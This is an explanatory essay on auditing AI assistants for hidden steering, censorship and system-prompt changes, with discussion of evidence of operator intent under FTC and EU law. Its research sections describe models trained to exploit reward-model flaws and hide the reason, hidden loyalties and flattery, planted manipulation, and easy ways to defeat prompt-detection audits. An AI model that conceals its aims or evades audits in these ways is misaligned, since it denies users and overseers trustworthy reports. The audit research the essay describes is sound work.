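The paper concludes that Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek R1 actively apply censorship policies, but it has very little evidence for this in Llama 3.1. About 87% of Llama 3.1's replies to the topic questions were irrelevant, nonsensical or repeated the prompt, and the researchers excluded these when calculating the 26.7% figure. Outright refusals made up only 3.5% of all its replies.

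DeepSeek made one of the tested models by further training a Llama 70B model on answers from its own R1. The new model refused the original prompts less often than Llama 3.3 70B did, but it refused the bare topics about 12 times as often. DeepSeek's consumer app and its filters weren't involved, which suggests that the additional refusals came from DeepSeek's extra training. The model could have learned to refuse these topics from R1's answers without anyone choosing that behavior for it.

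Many of the topics concern violence or hatred, however, so a cautious model might refuse to discuss them for safety reasons rather than because of political censorship. The test can also miss censorship, because a model can agree to answer questions about Tibet and then refuse the first one. Asking for an uncontroversial fact about each topic would reduce both problems.

The researchers also tried to erase the concept of politics from two models' internal representations, which requires access to the weights. Llama 3.1's refusal rate fell from 63% to 15%, and OLMo's from 21% to 9%. This suggests that political content had triggered many of Llama's refusals. But the same procedure made LlamaGuard 3, a related safety model, stop working, so some of the drop may be due to damage to the models.

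### Matching patterns to layers

The table shows which layers each observable pattern points to. Several patterns that point to the same layer are much stronger evidence than one pattern alone.

| Observable pattern | Layers it favours | Explanations it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An answer appears and then vanishes, or the traffic contains text that the page hides | Output filter | A technical fault, if it happens only once |
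| An error arrives before any text, for the same question every time | Input filter | A filter reacting to one harmless word, or one that belongs to the model's host |
| A normally worded refusal arrives in some runs, with no sign of a filter | Post-training or system prompt | An output filter that sends a stock message |
| The app refuses, but the same model answers through the API | Filter, system prompt or retrieval in the app | A different model version, or ordinary variation between runs |
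| The bare model refuses without the company's prompt or filters | Post-training | Ignorance, or refusals copied from another model |
| A model refuses in two languages while foreign models answer in both | Post-training, system prompt or filter | Training data whose effects carry over between languages |
| A model answers permitted topics well and banned ones wrongly | Gaps in the training data | Training to evade the banned topics |
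| One model favours a government more in that country's language | Training data | Different post-training, search results or instructions for each language |
| A model completes distinctive phrases from state media | Training data | Whether those phrases affect its other answers |
| A model refuses a topic even without a harmful request | Post-training, system prompt or filter tied to the topic | General caution about violent subjects, or confusion about the question |

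## Tests on systems with known hidden instructions

An auditor who attributes a pattern of answers to a particular layer can seldom check whether the attribution is right. Suppose the auditor tests 20 assistants and concludes that five steer their users. Unless the operators open their records, nobody can tell how many of those five conclusions are wrong, or how many of the other 15 assistants also steer their users.

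Researchers can count an audit's misses and false alarms by testing it on systems they have set up themselves. They plant an instruction or train in a behaviour, as Wu and colleagues did with their airline sponsors, and check whether the audit finds it. They also need to test systems with nothing planted, because otherwise an audit that flags every assistant would appear to make no errors.

### An alarm for changed instructions

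Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a way to detect when an operator has rewritten a system prompt. The auditor writes a few open questions on a sensitive topic, asks each one several times and saves the answers. Some weeks later, the auditor asks them all again. Software converts every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then averages the old and new embeddings separately and measures how closely the two averages point in the same direction (their cosine similarity).

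Answers vary from run to run, so the two averages always differ a little. A permutation test estimates whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. For each question, the software shuffles the old and new answers together, splits them at random into two new batches and measures the similarity again. It repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a similarity as low as the real one or lower. The software flags a change if the p-value is below 5%.

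In a small example, each embedding is a single number instead of hundreds. One question gets the old answers 1, 2 and 3 and the new answers 7, 8 and 9, so the averages are 6 apart. There are 20 ways to divide six answers into two batches of three, and only two put the averages that far apart: the real division and the same division with the batches swapped. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%, which is too high to trigger the alarm even though the batches don't overlap. If a second question gives the same numbers, there are 400 ways to divide the answers and only two are as extreme, so the p-value falls to 0.5%.

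Kröger and Barkett compared answers under a neutral system prompt with answers under the same prompt plus a slanted addition. Some additions gave the model a religious identity. Others gave it a belief in a political conspiracy theory and told it to let its values guide its answers without mentioning them. The questions in that experiment were about politics in general, not about the theory. They also compared batches of answers produced under unchanged conditions.

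| Planted change | Changes detected | False alarms when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Religious identity (three models) | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Conspiracy belief (three models) | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Christian slant in Grok 4's published prompt | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Only the Grok 4 row is from a test with a realistic prompt, and all 37 detections in it are of the same edit, so it shows little beyond the method's ability to catch that edit reliably. The neutral prompts in the other rows were about a sentence long, so an added line had far more weight than it would in a 30,000-character prompt.

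A model update would also produce a positive result. The test checks only whether two batches of answers came from the same source, and a new model version, a different temperature (the setting for randomness) or a new search engine changes the source just as an instruction does. Kröger and Barkett assume that the model stays fixed, which an outsider can't check. They also cite earlier work in which typing errors in a system prompt were enough to produce a detectable shift.

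The false-alarm column includes only alarms raised when nothing had changed. The researchers never tried a harmless change, such as an instruction to write shorter answers, so the column doesn't show how often one would set off the test. Operators change their products often, so most alarms on a real assistant would probably have innocent causes. Even if a product never changed, an auditor who ran the test every week at the 5% level would expect two or three alarms a year by chance.

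The auditor can narrow down the possible causes by running the same test on questions about cooking or travel. A model update should shift those answers too, while a political instruction might not. The auditor can then use paired prompts to check whether the political answers moved towards one side.

### Recognising a system prompt

White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, addressed the related question of whether two conversations come from the same model running the same system prompt. A "detective" model held ordinary conversations with the target instead of asking fixed questions, and a separate program scored how likely two transcripts were to match. The researchers trained the program on conversations from 15 system prompts and tested it on conversations from five others. In every non-matching pair, both sides ran on the same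 model, so the program could tell them apart only by the effects of their prompts.

The results are given as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching one. Guessing gives 0.5. The program reached 0.77 with one conversation on each side of the pair, 0.83 with five and 0.94 with 50.

An AUC of 0.94 still allows many errors. At one threshold, with 50 conversations on each side, the program recognised 76% of pairs that shared a prompt and wrongly matched 7% of pairs that didn't. An auditor could check for undisclosed prompt changes by comparing last month's conversations with this month's and raising an alarm when they don't match. At the same threshold, the auditor would miss about 7% of changes and raise a false alarm 24% of the time when the prompt hadn't changed. A different threshold would lower one error rate and raise the other.

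White and colleagues also tried the program on the public chatbots of five airlines. They removed the airlines' names, scrambled destinations and flight numbers, and dropped the first exchange. The AUC for telling the chatbots apart was 0.87 without pooling and 0.93 with it. This task is much easier than noticing one new sentence in one airline's prompt, because the chatbots may well run on different models and have different tools and company policies. In a separate test on known prompts, classifiers distinguished a prompt from its short summary with nearly 99% accuracy, but their accuracy fell below 80% when they had to distinguish a prompt from a paraphrase.

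An auditor with a leaked prompt can also use such methods to check whether an app is running it. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied the case of a company that suspects a rival of copying its prompt. Their method compares the suspect system's answers with the original system's answers and with answers given under an unrelated prompt from the same field. Its AUC was 0.88 when the suspect and original systems ran on the same model and averaged 0.73 when they ran on different models.

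The choice of questions made a large difference. The prompt accounted for 43% of the variation in answers to maths word problems but only 2% in answers to a general-knowledge test, where most questions have one right answer whatever the prompt. Chen and colleagues raised the AUC on fresh questions from 0.88 to 0.98 by keeping only the knowledge questions whose answers had differed most between the two prompts.

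The method is also easy to defeat. On a task with short answers, one added sentence asking for a formal tone cut the AUC from 0.98 to 0.55. An operator could make a prompt harder to detect this way, either deliberately or as a side effect of changing the assistant's style.

*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) fingerprints a model's configuration by asking it to write a random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun". Models are bad at randomness, and their biases differ between configurations. The researchers collected sequences from 237 configurations of 25 open-weight models, varying the system prompt, temperature and degree of weight compression. With 32 requests, their classifier identified the right configuration 77% of the time. It did worse on the two political prompts, recognising a conservative persona 57% of the time and a liberal one 55%.

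The classifier did much worse on configurations it had no record of. When the researchers left 10% of configurations out of the reference collection, it flagged 41% of the missing ones as unknown, and only 23% of its flags were correct. Undisclosed steering is this harder case, because an operator that steers in secret won't have given auditors a sample of the steered version. The method suits a regulator who wants to confirm that a product hasn't changed since the regulator examined it.

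### An auditing game with four teams

Audits also have to find behaviour that a developer has trained into the model. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which auditors tried to find such a behaviour and its cause.

During training, a model called a reward model often scores an assistant's answers. Anthropic invented 52 flaws for reward models, such as scoring any recipe higher if it contains chocolate, and taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that they were real. It trained Claude to exploit most of them. Claude then exploited the rest too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model. Finally, Anthropic trained it never to admit why it did this.

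Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. After they had explored it freely, Anthropic told them one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. The three teams that could study both the model and a sample of its training data answered correctly, while the fourth, which had no access to the data, failed.

The training data was decisive because it contained documents describing the flaws, so any team that found them had the answer. On the quickest team, one researcher took 90 minutes, using a tool that identifies concepts active inside the model. Anthropic later found the same documents with a plain search of the training data for text about unintended AI behaviour. It warns that real training data may contain no such clear explanation, and that four teams are too few for strong conclusions. Even if access made no difference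 and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the data.

Outsiders who audit ChatGPT or Grok, like the losing team, can't see the training data, but they may still see odd behavior that results from it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. Before the concealment training, the model readily explained that its odd habits came from flaws in reward models. Afterwards it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew the cause. It still exploited the flaws as often as before, adding pointless decimals and film recommendations to its answers. An auditor could easily have measured these habits but could not have relied on the model to explain them.

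### AuditBench

A game with human teams is slow, and nobody who has learned the answer can play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which examined 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours included favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, criticising AI regulation when someone mentioned a specific law, and flattering every user.

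The researchers trained models to show each behaviour, using either documents describing it or sample conversations showing it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. This produced four models for each behaviour, or 56 in all. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

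The table shows the success rates of the black-box tools. In the three with the highest rates, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 test inputs at a time.

| Tool | Success | Control the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% | Adding to the system prompt |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0% | Sending text without the chat format |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% | Choosing whose turn the model writes |
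| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% | Fixing the first words of an answer |
| Reading reports of automated test conversations | 30.9% | Running hundreds of conversations |

The paper calls all of these tools "black-box" because they use only inputs and outputs. But a user of a consumer app can't send text without the chat format, make the model write the user's messages or choose the first words of its answer. Even in ordinary conversations, the investigator used its own system prompts, which most APIs allow and apps don't. The 58% therefore doesn't show how much an outsider could find in ChatGPT, and even 35.5% may be too high. Anyone who has a model's weights can use all of these tools, but only on the model itself, not the deployed product.

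One case shows how the missing controls limit an audit. A model praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it and treated other people normally. In ordinary conversation the investigator rarely noticed, since it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic employee. When the investigator made the model write the user's messages with the help of the second model, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had trained the model to show it.

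Success also depended heavily on the training. Across the tools, the success rate averaged 51.3% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger concealment training. On the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. The best tool overall, raw text continuation with a helper, succeeded on more than 80% of runs with the document-trained models. The paper's overall average implies that it succeeded on only about 31% of runs with the others. Companies usually shape an assistant's manner with example answers, so the conversation-trained models are probably closer to a product that someone has steered through training.

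Tools that look inside the model did worse on average than the best tools in the table. One of them, meant to make the model more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%. It often produced false confessions, which the investigator wasted time following up.

AuditBench measures how often investigators miss a hidden behavior much better than how often they report one that isn't there. All 56 of its models have a hidden behavior, and the scoring does not penalize an investigator for getting nine guesses out of ten wrong. A journalist's investigation of a company would not be a success if only one of ten published suspicions were correct.

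### Judge models and rare steering

Auditors usually use judge models to search large numbers of answers for steering. To measure the judges' errors, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (*Unknown Unknowns*, 2026) wrote instructions that made two small models steer on chosen topics and behave normally on others. The steering took ten forms, including commercial promotion, political slant, false claims of expertise and emotional pressure. Half of the 4,000 test prompts triggered the steering.

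Judges then read each prompt and answer. In one condition the researchers described the kind of steering to look for, in another they described all ten kinds, and in a third they asked only whether the answer was manipulative.

| Judge | What it was told | Clean answers wrongly flagged | Steered answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The right kind | 10% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | All ten kinds | 29% | 9% |
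| GPT-4.1 | No kinds | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | The right kind | 11% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | All ten kinds | 21% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | No kinds | 10% | 27% |
| o3 | The right kind | 10% | 22% |
| o3 | All ten kinds | 13% | 33% |
| o3 | No kinds | 3% | 52% |

The newer GPT-5.4 was no better overall than GPT-4.1. Without a description, o3, which reasons before it answers, missed more than half of the steered answers, while Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% but flagged 66% of the clean ones. Some of these flags may be correct, since an answer can be manipulative even if nobody planted the manipulation, but the researchers also found that judges flagged plainly harmless text.

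Knowing what to look for helps when auditing whole models as well as single answers. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits detected a model's narrow loyalty only when the auditors already knew whom it favoured, and usually missed it even then.

In the test half of the answers were steered, but in a real product the share could be tiny, and then most alarms are false. If π is the share of steered answers, the share of alarms that are correct (the precision) is

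precision = (share caught × π) / (share caught × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π))

A judge that catches 90% of steered answers and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would be better than most of the judges in the table. If it read 10,000 answers, of which 100 (1%) were steered, it would catch 90 of those and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged answers, about 15%, would actually be steered. With GPT-4.1's average error rates when it was told what to look for, the figure would be about 8%.

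Srivastav and colleagues conclude that bans on manipulative AI, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, will be hard to enforce until detection improves. That follows if enforcement means finding individual steered answers in general traffic. An auditor with a specific suspicion has an easier task, because asking only about the suspected topic raises the share of steered answers. If 20% of the answers about an operator's owner are steered, then in every 100 answers the same judge catches 18 of the 20 steered ones and wrongly flags four others, so 82% of its flags are correct.

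The auditor can also show that some answers are steered without knowing which ones. On that topic, the judge would flag 22% of answers, compared with 5% from an unsteered version of the assistant. By the sample-size formula given earlier, about 60 different prompts for each version would usually be enough to detect the difference. If 1% of answers were steered, the judge would flag 5.85% instead of 5%, and the auditor would need about 11,000 prompts for each version. Both calculations assume that the auditor has an unsteered version for comparison.

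A second judge could recheck the alarms. If its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, the share of alarms that are correct would rise from 15% to 77%. But judge models tend to share mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller.

### How far the test systems resemble products

Most of these tests are easier than real audits in some respects. In *Unknown Unknowns*, the steering was overt and fit within a single answer. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model narrowly on one behaviour may leave traces that make it easier to audit than a model that picked up a bias gradually. The investigators also knew there was something to find.

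In other respects the tests may be too hard. The models in the auditing game and in AuditBench were trained in concealment, but an operator that adds a line to a system prompt may not bother to hide it. A low success rate on AuditBench therefore doesn't mean outsiders would miss a careless instruction, such as the one about Musk and Trump that Grok's users found in February 2025.

None of these researchers planted a slanted search index, a biased memory system or a political output filter in their test systems, so nobody knows how often an audit would catch one.

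Auditors can measure some of their own error rates before they accuse a company. A colleague takes the best available copy of the assistant's system prompt and prepares many versions, some with a steering instruction and others with only harmless edits, such as a request for shorter answers. The auditors then run the planned test on each version through the API without knowing which ones contain steering. If the test flags none of 60 harmless versions, they can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate for edits like those is below about 5%.

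Those rates would apply to the API copy, not to the app. Only the operator can plant instructions in the live app and invite outsiders to look for them.

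## What an audit can show about the operator's intent

Suppose an auditor has shown that the café owner's assistant recommends Brand A's payroll service far more often than rival assistants do. A journalist who then writes that the operator is steering its users may be making up to four separate claims:

- the operator caused the slant
- the operator knew about it
- the operator wanted it
- the operator hid it

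An operator that switches to a new search engine may unknowingly cause its assistant to recommend Brand A more often. If a customer complains and the operator checks, it knows about the slant but may see it only as a nuisance. An operator that has signed a deal with Brand A probably wanted the slant, but it has hidden nothing if it labels Brand A as a partner. An operator can also welcome a slant it did not cause, such as one toward Brand A that was already in the developer's model.

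An operator may not know that its assistant is slanted, so silence alone is poor evidence of deliberate concealment. An instruction never to mention a partnership is much better evidence, as is a public denial by someone who knew about the slant. Evidence that one person knew doesn't show that others did, since an engineer may have written an instruction that the chief executive has never seen.

### Ranking the evidence

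The table runs roughly from the weakest evidence of intent to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A stable difference in answers | Something in the system produces a slant | The cause may be the developer's training or the web |
| A match with the operator's interests | The operator may have wanted the slant | Chance or popularity can produce the same match |
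| A sudden change on one subject, on a known date | Someone may have changed the system | A model update or new search results can have the same effect |
| A document, such as a prompt or an internal message | Its writer knew, and perhaps wanted the slant | It may be fake, out of date or never used |
| An admission | Whatever the operator concedes at its own expense | The rest of the statement may shift the blame |
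| Sworn testimony, checked against records | Potentially all four claims | Witnesses may forget, lie or never have known |

The ranking of evidence about intent can change with the circumstances. A message written before anyone complained may be better evidence of what its writer wanted than testimony two years later, because the writer had no accusation to answer. Parts of an admission can also differ in credibility. xAI's confirmation of its February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump was credible because it embarrassed the company, but its claim that an employee was to blame was less so because it protected the company.

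A match between an assistant's slant and the operator's interests is stronger evidence of intent when it is less likely to arise by accident. An accidental slant between two political parties will favour the operator's preferred party about half the time, so even if deliberate steering always favours that party, a match is only about twice as likely under steering as under accident. If the operator stands to gain from Brand A, one of ten equally plausible payroll brands, a match is ten times as likely under steering. But if Brand A is the market leader and other assistants already favour it 60% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.7.

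### From 10% to 25%

Bayes' rule turns such a ratio into a probability. All the numbers in this example are invented.

An auditor starts by assuming that, among slants like the one towards Brand A, there is one deliberate case for every nine innocent ones. The prior odds are therefore 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. The auditor reports the slant to the operator and repeats the test six months later. Suppose that 90% of deliberate slants would still be there, but only 30% of innocent ones. The slant is still there, which is three times as likely if it was deliberate:

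new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/9 × 3 = 1/3

Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25%, and counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such slants, 100 are deliberate and 900 are innocent. If 90 of the deliberate cases and 270 of the innocent ones remain, deliberate cases make up 90 of 360, or 25%.

So a slant that benefits the operator and remains after a complaint may still be innocent three times out of four. To raise the probability of deliberate steering to 95% from the same starting point, the auditor would need evidence 171 times as likely under deliberate steering as under innocent explanations. An authentic internal message about favouring Brand A might provide that evidence, but repeating the audit won't, because an innocent slant would reappear just as reliably.

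The prior is the least certain number, since nobody knows what share of slants is deliberate and the publicly known cases are a biased sample. With a likelihood ratio of 3, prior odds of 1 to 99 give only a 3% probability that the slant is deliberate, while even odds give 75%. An auditor's report is therefore more useful if it gives the likelihood ratio, with the reasons for it, rather than a single probability of guilt.

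### A slant that serves the operator and survives a complaint

Without a document showing intent, the main argument for it is that the pattern benefits the operator and continues after the operator has been told about it. The strength of this argument depends on which innocent explanation it is weighed against.

This evidence is weakest at ruling out training data as the cause of a slant. Models can absorb a preference for a famous brand, or for a government with tight control of its media, without anyone at the AI company choosing it. Such a slant often benefits whoever is already prominent, and it tends to persist after complaints because retraining is slow. If 80% of innocent slants would last six months, the ratio in the example drops from 3 to about 1.1 and the probability from 25% to 11%. The auditor can check this explanation by testing models whose makers have no stake in the matter.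 If those models share the slant, the operator's interests probably don't explain it.

Legal caution is harder to distinguish from steering because the two differ only in aim. A company that avoids a subject for fear of a lawsuit has still caused the slant, knows about it and wants it. If legal risk is the reason, the answers should change at a border or when a law takes effect, and the assistant should be equally careful about other subjects that carry the same risk. Even when answers follow legal risk, the reason may remain unclear. The Oversight Board found that refusals tracked speech restrictions but declined to name the cause.

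If the assistant is tailoring its answers, the slant should change direction with the user. Someone who has praised Brand B in earlier chats should hear more about Brand B. An operator with a deal to promote Brand A would push everyone towards Brand A, though perhaps not equally hard. Camargo describes a hypothetical system that pushes harder on users it expects to be receptive, but does not claim that any company runs one. Because the size of the slant could vary between users in either case, its direction is a better test of whether the assistant is tailoring its answers or promoting a brand.

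Innocent slants should also affect subjects in which the operator has no interest, and most should disappear once someone reports them. If only 10% of them lasted six months, the ratio in the example would rise to 9 and the probability to 50%.

Steering by a rogue employee is as deliberate as steering by official policy, so it can produce exactly the same answers, but the operator didn't approve it. If the steering persists after managers learn of it, that is strong evidence against this explanation, at least when the cause is a line in the system prompt. Managers could delete such a line in minutes, so if they leave it there, they have in effect approved it.

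If the behavior continues after the operator is told about it, that is good evidence against an error or a rogue employee, but little evidence about whether training data or legal caution is the cause. An auditor who doesn't compare the assistant with models whose operators have no stake in the topic can easily mistake slow retraining for a policy.

### When leaving it alone becomes a choice

An operator that didn't create a slant can still decide to keep it. This is a fair description only if the operator knew about the slant, could reasonably have reduced it, and had enough time to do so. Angry posts on social media are weak evidence that the operator knew. A report with the prompts, the answers and the margin of error is much stronger evidence, especially if the operator acknowledged receiving it.

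The time allowed for a fix should depend on which layer needs changing. A week is plenty for deleting a sentence from a prompt, but retraining can take months and may damage something else. The operator may also dispute that the answers are slanted. If it publicly explains why it considers them fair, it has made its choice openly.

An auditor can test for selective tolerance without inside access. Suppose the auditor reports 40 slants of similar size, 20 that help the operator and 20 that hurt it. Six months later, the operator has fixed 15 of the slants that hurt it and 5 of those that help it. If it were equally likely to fix either kind, a gap at least that large would occur about 0.4% of the time. The auditor would have to match the two groups by likely cause, since the slants that help the operator might be harder to fix. The result would show that the operator tolerates slants in its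 favour, though not that it wanted them in the first place.

### US consumer law

Under US consumer law, a practice can be deceptive even if the operator didn't mean to deceive anyone. The Federal Trade Commission enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In a policy on disguised advertising, the FTC (2016) describes a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is likely to affect their decisions. Intent is not part of that test. In a comment on a proposed FTC policy statement, Sayyed (2026) calls it well settled that a company's motive is irrelevant to liability, citing a 2005 appeals court decision. Knowledge can still matter for penalties. For example, the FTC Act allows fines for breaking one of the agency's trade rules only if the company knew, or circumstances imply that it knew, that the rule prohibited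 its conduct.

The comment responds to the FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, issued on 1 July 2026. The reasoning is that AI companies have told consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best possible answer, so consumers expect answers free of undisclosed aims. A company that secretly designs its system to pursue another aim may therefore be deceiving them.

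Law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026), quotes the FTC's main example of what the proposal covers, "training a model surreptitiously to produce ideologically motivated distortions" in answers to factual questions, for instance to correct what the developer considers historical injustices. The proposal does not cover ordinary hallucinations, which are false statements that models produce because of technical limits.

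Under the FTC's proposal, a company's reason for steering does not excuse it. The FTC's examples of such reasons include ideology, public pressure and avoiding liability under state law, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington. An auditor therefore has to consider legal caution as an alternative explanation for steering. The proposal singles out Colorado's AI law, which the FTC says could push companies to alter accurate answers to avoid claims of discrimination. The FTC also argues that federal law overrides state laws that require deception. Sayyed replies that a company could obey both federal and state law by altering its answers and telling users that it does so.

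The FTC would have to show that the steering was deliberate. The law firm Steptoe says the FTC is targeting deliberate design choices, whatever the motive. Showing that a choice was deliberate is easier than proving that a company wanted to help a party, but an audit of answers alone can't do it with certainty. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* points out that the FTC has no test for telling whether a mistake was honest or deliberate.

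Whether a company hid its aims also matters, because it can avoid liability by disclosing them. The disclosure has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a sentence in the terms of service doesn't qualify.

The public could comment until 31 July. PYMNTS later reported that the FTC had not finalised the proposal or said when it might. Even a final version would carry little legal force, since a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, according to the law firm BCLP (2026).

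### Critics and defenders

Sayyed supports the disclosure standard and the exclusion of hallucinations but objects to much of the rest. Sayyed considers slogans such as "truth-seeking AI companion" vague boasts that the law doesn't treat as promises. The FTC would need surveys or similar evidence to show that consumers hear a specific promise in them. Instead, it relies on a figure that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. This shows that people rely on the answers, but not what they believe about the AI's training.

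The FTC's examples also all lean in one political direction, while the proposal exempts safety refusals that equally deny users what they asked for. Sayyed adds that the FTC's main factual support for the claim that companies train models to distort facts is one news story about an employee's remarks. The story, from Fox News, was about Anthropic. A second-hand account of a remark is weak evidence even of what that employee wanted, and no evidence that anyone trained a model accordingly.

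In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) contrasts the FTC's mostly hypothetical examples with the Oversight Board's measured refusals. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) that the Constitution forbids the agency to judge what is true.

In the announcement by the FTC (2026), its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, defended the consultation as a way to learn about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, calls the proposal an important step in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial* (2026), but wants companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on the state media of hostile governments. That would extend the policy to slants that nobody at the AI company chose, and require companies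 to trace influences that they may not be able to trace.

The most useful suggestion for auditors is Sayyed's own, which would limit the policy to facts that someone can check, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. OpenAI's promise that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers seems checkable. If the experiment with randomly timed ads showed that ads do influence the answers, the FTC could argue that the promise was false without knowing what anyone at OpenAI intended.

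### What EU rules require

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of distorting people's decisions, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act's recitals add that the company need not have intended the harm, but the word "purposefully" may still let a company argue that its assistant's slant was an accident. The harm requirement is a bigger obstacle, since a café owner who pays slightly too much for payroll software has hardly suffered significant harm.

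Consumer law fits paid recommendations better. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from showing search results without clearly disclosing paid placement. It is unclear whether an assistant's answer counts as a search result, but the directive also prohibits hiding the commercial intent of a practice when doing so is likely to change a consumer's decision. Authorities do not have to prove intention or negligence to order a trader to stop.

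The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to mark each advertisement, name the advertiser and, if different, whoever paid for it, and explain the main reasons the user is seeing it. The Act defines online platforms as services that store users' content and distribute it to the public, which doesn't obviously describe a private chat with an assistant.

To prove hidden advertising, a European regulator mainly needs to establish a commercial relationship. An audit can show that one assistant began to favour Brand A more the week after a rumoured deal, but the proof of payment is in a contract, which a black-box audit can't access.

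### A prompt as evidence in Shanghai

A developer's intent may matter a great deal in a criminal case, and a system prompt can help show it. Lin and colleagues describe a case in which a Shanghai court sent two developers of an AI companion app to prison. The court found that they had written and modified system prompts to get around the model's ethical limits, so that the app would produce prohibited content for profit. Such instructions are hard to write by accident, so the prompts were evidence of what the developers intended as well as of what caused the app's output.

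Lin and colleagues draw a broad conclusion from the case when they say it established that whoever controls the system prompt is legally responsible. They rely on an article from the legal news site JD Supra, and ordinary judgments in China don't bind other courts. The case also concerned forbidden content, not covert influence over users. A prompt that told an assistant to mention Brand A first would be equally good evidence of what its author wanted, but the author might not have broken any law.

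### What inside access could add

Remote attestation, a hardware-signed record of what an operator runs, would mostly help with the claims about cause and hiding. An operator could publish its system prompt and have the hardware sign a fingerprint (a short code that changes if any character does) of the prompt actually running. Anyone could then check whether the two match. In July 2025, such a check would have revealed that Grok was running instructions missing from xAI's public repository. Signed records would also date every change, so an auditor could see whether an edit came before or after a deal.

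A matching fingerprint would not show what the model learned in training. Retrieved pages and notes about the user also differ between chats, so the operator would have to attest to the rules for choosing them, and someone would have to read those rules. A signed attestation would still not show why an engineer wrote a particular line.

Evaluators inside the company can ask about its intent. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements in mid-November with four embedded assessors, including METR. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information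 and ask for delays.

Evaluators with access to a company's internal records could in principle compare a prompt's edit history with the messages of the people who approved it, which would give direct evidence about who knew of the steering and what they wanted. They could do this only if the agreed scope includes political or commercial steering. METR, for example, usually studies the dangers of highly capable AI, and a company would probably call the terms of an advertising deal confidential.

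The evaluators also have access only by invitation, whereas a regulator can compel answers. In 2025 the FTC ordered seven chatbot companies to report on their safety practices, data handling and ways of making money (PPC Land, 2026). Sayyed suggests that the FTC use the same power to find out whether the steering Sayyed describes happens.
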